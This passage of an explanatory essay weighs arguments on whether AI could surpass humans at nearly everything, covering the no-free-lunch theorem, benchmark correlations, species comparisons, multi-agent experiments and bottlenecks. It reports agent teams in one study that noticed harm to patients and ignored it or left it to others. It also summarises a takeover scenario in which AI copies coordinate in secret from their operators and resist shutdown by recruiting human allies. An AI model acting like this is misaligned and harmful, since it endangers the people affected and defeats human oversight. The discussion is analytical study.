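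Yudkowsky arranges predictors by how many kinds of pattern they can learn. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is right only about coins with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate. At the top is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that, like Lattimore and Hutter's simplest-function rule, can learn any pattern a short program could produce. In a world full of patterns, each predictor is more general than the one before. People can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because it obeys the same physics as the Earth.

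He agrees that any learner needs some experience before it can solve a specific problem. But the theorem doesn't show whether it needs three days of experience or thirty years, and a claim that AI can't overtake people depends on how much it needs.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | Does the theorem prove it? |
|---|---|
| No system is best on every conceivable problem | Yes |
| No system can beat humans at nearly every task in this world | No |
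| With limited resources, a generalist will lose to a specialist at the specialist's own task | No, but it is plausible for other reasons |

Chollet needs a claim about tasks in this world, but the theorem supports only a claim about the average over all conceivable problems. On that average, a person does no better than an octopus or a coin toss. Yet people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, as Yudkowsky points out, and he doesn't mind if someone prefers not to call that a gap in intelligence. The theorem doesn't rule out people's advantage over octopuses, so it can't show that nothing will surpass people.

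Blake Richards, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, takes a position between the two. He accepts that the theorem rules out a system that is good at every possible task. But he said in an interview that those tasks include bizarre ones that nobody wants an AI to do, and that there is no proof that a system can't be good at all the tasks people care about. Humans show that a system can be at least as general as a human, and he thought a more general one might be possible too.

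Richards still doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, design new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. He thought experiments with Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that learned hundreds of different tasks, showed that training on related tasks still helped more than training on everything. This is a reasonable kind of evidence, but it concerns the networks of 2022 and, unlike a theorem, could be overturned by better ones.

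### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people think they are general only because they can't see what they are missing. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because humans lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

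Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Universal intelligence would mean performing well in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean a design that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he found it remarkable that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

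LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". According to a news report on the investment site Webull, he conceded that a brain could in theory compute anything, but said it is very inefficient at most problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

A rough count supports him on the last point. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different states, so it can represent at most that many functions. But there are about 2^(4.5 × 10¹⁵) ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of just 52 yes-or-no inputs. The brain can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions, even for problems this small.

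The same count applies to any computer with finite memory, so it doesn't show that machines can't overtake humans. Nearly all of the missing functions are also useless, patternless lists of answers. And if people are as narrow as LeCun believes, a machine has more room to outperform them, as his chess example shows.

Hassabis's definition has a different weakness, because it is very easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, given enough time. A contest with people would depend on how quickly a system learns the tasks that come up, and a system that could in theory learn everything eventually might still learn them slowly.

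### Generalists and specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors expanded his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that AI developers should aim for specialised systems instead of general ones. A system with a fixed supply of energy has less available for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, an effect known as negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein structures, and they conclude that an AI that does this should not also be the one that folds laundry.

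The energy argument is strongest when the list of tasks is infinite, because each task's share then falls to zero. The list of human tasks is long but finite, and many of them share skills. A system that learns to read well for legal work does not have to learn to read again for medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on related tasks can help, and that a broad system might match the specialist if it specialised internally. Some large models already do something like this by sending different inputs to different parts of the network.

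A generalist could lose to every specialist and still beat people. Suppose the best chess program is rated 800 points above the best human, and a general system is rated halfway between them. The general system would score only 9% against the chess program but 91% against the human.

A generalist can also use the specialist as a tool. An AI that plays chess poorly could run a chess program, provided it knew when to do so and could enter the position correctly. People can run the same program, so access to tools gives an AI no advantage by itself. Any advantage would come from being better at choosing tools, checking the results and combining them, which are fairly general skills.

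Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define it as a system's ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns.

Setting this goal means accepting most of what Chollet denied. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any task would be generally superior in every way that matters in a contest, even if it needed some retraining before each new task. The paper is a serious argument about how to build AI and what to call it, but it doesn't support the view that machines can't be generally superior to people.

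### Why one learner can handle many kinds of data

How well one system can do at many tasks depends partly on how much the tasks have in common. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on many subjects, and most of the labels took up far less space than a full list would. Random labels, like those in most of the theorem's possible problems, can hardly be compressed at all.

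Goldblum and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on data it was plainly unsuited to. This type of network is designed for photographs and assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture in which every pixel stood for one column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, but the network still predicted the labels well. They calculated how well it should do on new data given only that it had found a simple rule, and this accounted for almost all of its performance.

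Language models also have a bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially less probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, needs only a short formula, (2 + *i*) × *i*, where *i* counts up from 0. The larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than the smaller versions did. Even untrained networks with random settings produced simple repeating sequences more often than expected by chance.

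Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a computer could choose a suitable method for every new problem, although people often infer from the no-free-lunch theorem that an expert must do this. The computer could test 100 million candidate methods on 20,000 examples held back from training and keep the best one. With more than 99% probability, that method's error rate on new examples from the same source would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

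The calculation guarantees that the test results are reliable, but not that any of the candidates is good, so it doesn't answer Wolpert's question about why cross-validation works. In a world without patterns, all 100 million candidates would still do no better than chance. But where there are patterns to find, choosing a method for each problem takes few resources and no human expert.

Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that current designs can learn every simple rule. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they can't carry out many short algorithms that need more steps. The paper's experiments also concern ways of learning rather than finished systems. A network trained to predict clicks can't predict flight delays, even if the same kind of network can learn to do either. To see how general a finished system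 is, researchers have to give it many different tests.

### Do AI scores rise together?

Researchers have looked for a general factor like the human one among AI models. They calculate how much of the variation in scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) a single common component can explain. In human test batteries, the share is usually 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) report larger shares for AI, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

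| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, models since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The pattern holds even between quite different subjects. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. In Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks correlates positively. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, but they don't form a separate group, so models that do well on academic questions generally do well on these too.

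Zhu also found signs of more than one ability. With the linear methods that predicted best, using three components instead of one to predict scores on each of these four benchmarks from the other eleven reduced the error by about 4% of the total variation in scores. With methods based on decision trees, the single component did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second component, though it was barely detectable. It distinguished models that were good at multi-step tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics, and was nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

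The decline in the last row of the table is based on only four models. Four columns of random numbers for four models would give a leading component of roughly 60% by chance, so we can infer very little from 64%. Krakauer suggests that abilities have begun to separate as models specialise, but warns that the sample is too small to confirm it. The decline would matter if it were real, because it coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. However, there is no such decline in Zhu's larger and more recent sample.

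The number of abilities researchers find also depends on which models and tests they choose. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions studies that found one, two and three abilities, and attributes the differences to changes in the models over time and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

A bigger problem with treating these results like human ones is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Their developers had more computing power and better methods, and this alone makes scores rise together. In Zhu's analysis, release date accounts for about half of the differences between models on the common factor. After removing the effect of date, the factor explained about 60% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. Companies also train on much the same text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

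The shared improvement over time is important in its own right for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because it suggests that the methods companies use to improve their models raise many abilities at once, as we would expect if the tasks share structure. If each ability needed its own breakthrough, the correlations between different subjects should be much weaker.

But correlations between models can't show how AI compares with people. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a physics exam and 2%, 5% and 8% on a visual puzzle that most people solve 95% of the time. The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, yet all three are far worse than people at the puzzle. This makes it hard to put people and AI on one scale. The post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* attempts it, using four skills instead of one because some benchmarks are trivial for people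 and hard for AI.

### Kelly's objection and the uneven profile of AI

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a few months before Chollet's essay. He claimed that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of nuts, and calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic. He also argued that engineers can't make one design the best at everything, because improving one feature always makes something else worse.

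The lack of a single scale doesn't prevent one system from being better on every dimension. Athletics has no natural unit that combines running with throwing, but an Olympic decathlete would beat an average ten-year-old in all ten events. We can tell who is the better athlete without deciding how many seconds are worth a metre. We need an overall scale only when each side is better at something.

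Kelly's point about trade-offs is sound for designs that use the same resources and technology. A phone is a compromise between a camera, a computer and other devices, and a plain camera at the same price takes better pictures. But a modern phone takes better pictures than a 1995 digital camera and is faster than a 1995 desktop computer. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while a large data centre can use 100 million watts. Computers need far more energy than brains for some tasks, so that ratio doesn't measure how much better they could think. But engineers face different trade-offs from evolution because they aren't bound by the brain's limits on power and size.

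Eric Schwitzgebel and Kendra Chilson make a more careful version of Kelly's case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and call a system more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. Nobody can list all the possible goals and decide how much each should count, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices.

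The scores in common use depend on such choices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI sets its version of the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it excels in its field. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. These numbers can rank models on a chosen set of tests, but they don't measure how far AI is from surpassing people at everything.

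Schwitzgebel and Chilson expect AI to remain uneven because it works so differently from a brain. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody concludes from them that people lack intelligence. They also warn that an AI's high IQ score is no evidence that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) predicted an algorithm with an IQ of 300 but agreed with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone.

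Schwitzgebel and Chilson conclude that systems with superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. Their argument against general superiority is better than the theorem because it concerns the systems people build. But a different design only gives a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths. It doesn't show that the weakest ability will stay below the human level while all the others improve, especially when developers can look for weaknesses and train the next model to overcome them.

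Whether a remaining weakness matters depends on what the system is trying to do. An AI that writes software might not need to be good at visual puzzles, but an inability to notice its own mistakes could ruin almost any long project, just as one very poor skill ruins a researcher's output in Shockley's model. People could also supply the missing ability, and refusing to do so could hold the AI back as long as it had no other way to get it.

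## Comparisons beyond individuals: species, societies and copies of AI

Chollet's argument extrapolates from the human range of intelligence to whatever lies above it. Data on human careers can't test that extrapolation, so both sides turn to comparisons between species, between whole societies and, more recently, between single AI systems and teams of them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks the gap between two people is the wrong one to study. In his reply for MIRI, he describes all humans as "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and sexual reproduction limits how unusual its design could have been. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and their children would usually lack some, so natural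 selection could hardly favour the ability. Nearly everyone must therefore share the same complex mental machinery, with mostly small variations.

Brain size gives a rough idea of how much more species can differ than people do. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, while human brain volume has an SD of about 10%. A person whose brain was three times the human average would be 20 SD above it. Size is a crude measure of ability, since elephants have larger brains than people do, but the example shows that studies of people can cover only a small part of the possible range. *The Problem* likewise predicts that strong AI systems will fall well outside the human range.

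Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the idea that people are nearly identical in ability. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 Elo points. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses a wider scale, from about 300 for a beginner to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882, and cites estimates of around 3600 for the best possible machine. By these figures, the gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and the best possible machine. Computers also needed four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov.

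These figures show that people differ enormously in chess skill, but they are weak evidence of how much brains differ, because much of the difference between a beginner and Carlsen comes from years of practice. A remaining gap of 700 points is also large enough to decide a match, since under the Elo formula Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games against the perfect machine.

A better objection is that humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees do not control the leopards they live alongside, which sometimes kill them. Grace observes that elephants have not "won over gnats". If control rose steadily with intelligence, cleverer animals should dominate in many places. The pattern looks more like a threshold, below which more intelligence brings little extra control and above which it brings a great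 deal. We can't tell from this one case whether there is another threshold above humans.

### Culture and cooperation

Many sceptics think the threshold was cultural. On this view, humans dominate because they accumulate knowledge and cooperate, and a person alone is not especially formidable. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected much of the evidence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

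In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make warm enough clothing, and their intelligence didn't enable them to work out how in time. The comparison with the Inuit is a little unfair, because Inuit hunted in small groups, and the land might not have fed more than a hundred men even if they had been skilled hunters.

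The loss of tools in isolated populations is harder to explain by changes in people's brains. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people in an Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until migrants from Baffin Island taught them in the 1860s. Their brains can't have changed much in 40 years. Henrich argues that Tasmanians also lost bone tools and fishing equipment after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a small population has fewer experts to copy. That case is more controversial. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain such changes well.

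Henrich also uses an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social, such as copying a solution or following a gaze | 74% | About 35% | About 35% |

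The children were no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but about twice as good at learning from others. The social tasks may have favoured the children because the experimenters were human. The test also compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much closer to adulthood, so it doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about objects.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay based on Henrich's work, draws the most extreme conclusion, that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". It argues that people copy almost everything clever they do, including counting, which few would invent in a lifetime. It also asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to the next 50 years of research papers. Many would probably choose the papers.

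Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the accumulated discoveries of other people and from banks, markets and the internet, which help huge numbers of people work together.

Grace infers that an AI twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good, but could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else uses. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them, so we should not expect a machine slightly better than one person to outdo a whole weapons programme. Its power would also depend on whether people employed it, listened to it and gave it legal rights.

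Grace allows for an exception. If the hardest problem that anyone can solve is at level 9, a machine that can solve one at level 10 has surpassed all of humanity at that task, while being only slightly better than the best individual. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the importance of culture might strengthen the AI systems' position.

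Vinding argues that the human advance over chimpanzees can't happen again. Humans went from having no symbolic language to using it, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal. A later species or machine could improve on human physics, but it could not be the first to develop physics. Vinding thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly become far more capable than humans.

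But a difference in degree can also decide a conflict. At the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, both armies had language, writing and firearms, but the Anglo-Egyptian side also had machine guns and modern artillery. It lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. The battle also supports Vinding and Grace in one respect, because the winners' weapons came from generations of industry rather than from cleverer soldiers.

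### What culture required

Culture can't explain the whole difference between the species, because chimpanzees who grow up among people do not acquire human culture. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to spoken requests, but never learned to speak. In the 1970s, another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, learned more than 100 signs, but Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, concluded that Nim never used them to form sentences.

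Vinding accepts that humans differ mentally from chimpanzees in their ability to learn language, their strong tendency to learn from others, and how much they cooperate. All of these depend on the brain. Even *Limits to Learning* lists larger brains among humans' genetic adaptations to culture, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of "small to none".

Some of the evidence for chimpanzees' mental superiority is also weak. Vinding mentions their better working memory, but that claim rests largely on one chimpanzee, Ayumu, who could remember the positions of numbers flashed briefly on a screen. Ayumu had practised far more than the people he beat, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people could match him after training.

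So the cultural account changes Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it. Some change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge then produced most of humanity's power. But people with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which counts against the idea that a better brain quickly brings control by itself.

An AI would not have to repeat that wait, since it can learn from what people have already written. It could also accumulate knowledge in a new way, because, as Yudkowsky notes, every newborn human has to start from scratch, whereas a trained AI can pass everything it has learned to a copy. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggested that this might be the next threshold. The post's author replied that being able to do something at all, which is what separated humans from chimpanzees, may matter more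 than doing it much better than humans. Neither side can measure how large such a step would be before it happens.

### Nations and groups

If intelligence mostly produces benefits that other people share, studies of individual careers will understate its effects. Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that average ability matters much more to a country than individual ability does to a person. In estimates he made with W. Joel Schneider, an extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% more pay for an individual, but roughly 6% more income per person for a nation. At those rates, a worker with a 15-point advantage would earn about 16% more, while a country with the same advantage would have about 2.4 times the income per person.

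Jones suggests several reasons. People who score higher tend to save and cooperate more, and some products, such as microchips, are worthless if any one of many workers makes a serious mistake. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, partly based on this claim.

The national data are poor, however. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's 2002 collection, the source of most such figures, covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries, and many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the African studies in 2010 and found an average IQ of about 82 for sub-Saharan Africa, compared with less than 70 in Lynn and Vanhanen's work. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries.

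Even accurate scores would not show whether higher scores make countries richer or the reverse, because wealth pays for schooling, food and health care, which can all raise test scores. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann avoided some of the data problems by using international school tests, and found that countries with higher scores had grown faster. But Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye showed in 2017 that the link was much weaker when they compared scores with growth in the years after the tests. Jones's idea that ability benefits other people is plausible, but the sixfold ratio does not reliably measure the size of that benefit.

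Experiments on small groups measure ability more directly. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first of their two studies. This "collective intelligence" correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ (r = 0.15) or the highest IQ in the group (r = 0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

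Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the results in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data on more than 1,300 groups. They again found a common factor, and their results suggested that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. The two sides still disagree about how much member ability contributes, so these experiments can't show whether very able minds would automatically form a very able team.

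### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it can do things that people in practice can't, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

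*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one of Bostrom's chapters, gives some of his reasons for expecting machines to go far beyond brains. Electronic components can switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These ratios describe hardware, so a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. For example, a large group of fast human-level researchers might design a system of higher quality.

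Adding more thinkers is not equivalent to making one thinker faster. Suppose a project requires 10,000 hours of thought, and 1,000 of those hours must happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. If 1,000 people divide the other 9,000 hours perfectly, the project takes 1,009 hours. One person thinking 1,000 times faster would finish in 10 hours. According to the guide, groups also lose time on communication, although they may benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches.

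Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to illustrate how little numbers can help. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes their loss to the limits of human speech, which conveys little information and does so slowly. Kasparov also had the advantage of being able to read his opponents' public discussions, but the game still shows that thousands of people working together don't necessarily play better than one very strong player.

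Companies and governments are the nearest thing to collective superintelligence today. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations qualify only in a limited sense. Grace uses them to caution against inferring domination too quickly from capability. Corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, but they have not taken control of the world from everyone else. However, they are made of people who can refuse orders, resign or report a crime, and copies of an AI system might not do any of these things.

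### The argument from many copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent at all. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so the computers that trained the system could do enough work to run

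10³⁰ / (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies for a year

Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they might recruit human allies to rent others.

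The argument avoids Chollet's claim about IQ because it doesn't require any copy to be smarter than a person. It does require the copies to work together, which Karnofsky takes as a premise. *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* objects that he assumes the copies can coordinate fluidly across their entire population. Bostrom expects cooperation because duplicates could have the same goals. Recent experiments test whether shared goals are enough to make copies cooperate.

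*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same Claude model and had the same task. In one experiment, the agents had to write a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

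A manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and only one and five points for the two weakest. But when agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Teams of more capable models therefore did not consistently behave more like a single agent.

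Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent concentrated on its own part, so teams tested the finished program less often, and agents that noticed harm were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to four once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained the recommender results less well.

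Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Identical copies working on a common task thus made choices that one copy alone would not have made, but a fairly ordinary change in organisation largely corrected this.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a harder problem, in which each agent served a different user and the users competed for something scarce. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two tasks are scored as a percentage of the best possible outcome, and the third as the rate of successful bookings.

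| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Book urgent patients into a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Larger teams did worse at sharing the computing budget. As they grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In a fourth task, which involved group meals and travel bookings, agents often finalised an order before reading a message that should have changed it.

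These agents had no built-in common goal, so they are a poor model of copies that share one. Their failures were often easy to fix. Three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success in the clinic task from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's score. In the budget task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when a leader told the others to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. However, each task needed a different fix, which the researchers found by studying failed attempts.

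Being identical can be a handicap. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread out their requests to complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent saw a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine saw the same one. The most popular option's share of requests across all groups hardly changed, but the different numbers stopped the agents within a group from all making the same choice. Human groups have this variety without trying, but copies may have to create it, which in this case required only giving each agent a different number.

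Paliskara and colleagues mention that many agents working together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous mathematical prize problem. That fits Grace's exception for problems that no human could solve. Paliskara and colleagues also cite research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps must happen in order.

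Karnofsky's scenario involves hundreds of millions of copies, far more than the 52 agents in the largest teams in these experiments. The copies would need some way to divide the work, notice mistakes and agree on when to act, while hiding all of this from the people who run their computers. The experiments don't show that this is impossible, and the remedies suggest that better organisation could help a lot. But sharing a design and a task did not automatically make the agents well organised.

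## Bottlenecks: economic models and the record of AI in use

The sceptics' third argument is that the world limits what even a far superior intelligence can achieve. A team of AI copies, however well organised, still has to wait for experiments to finish, factories to deliver and people to agree.

### What intelligence has to wait for

One of the clearest lists of these limits comes from someone who expects AI to become very powerful. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He has in mind millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects five things to hold it back:

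- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often can't design an experiment until they have the results of the last one.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can.
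- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and many inefficient rules are hard to change without breaking them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Similarly, a laboratory that is waiting for its mice to grow would gain little from a smarter director.

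He still thinks that more talented researchers could speed up biology's most important discoveries at least tenfold. He estimates that there is about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together they account for more than half of the field's progress. A very small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

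This evidence is weaker than it looks. Because of the Matthew effect, the same people might keep making discoveries even if they were no more skilled than their rivals. A shortage of data also partly caused the CRISPR delay. Biologists couldn't tell what the repeated sequences were for until databases held enough viral genomes to show that some of the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would not have had those genomes.

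### The weak-link model

A short formula shows how much a bottleneck costs. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The denominator is the time the job now takes as a share of the time it took before.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
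|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a machine did 90% of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. Once the machine does its 90% a hundred times as fast as people, the job goes 9.2 times as fast, and speeding up that part further can only raise this to 10. Extending the hundredfold speed to nine-tenths of the remaining work raises it to 50. Results can therefore level off while the machine's intelligence keeps improving, because the work still done at human speed takes up nearly all the time.

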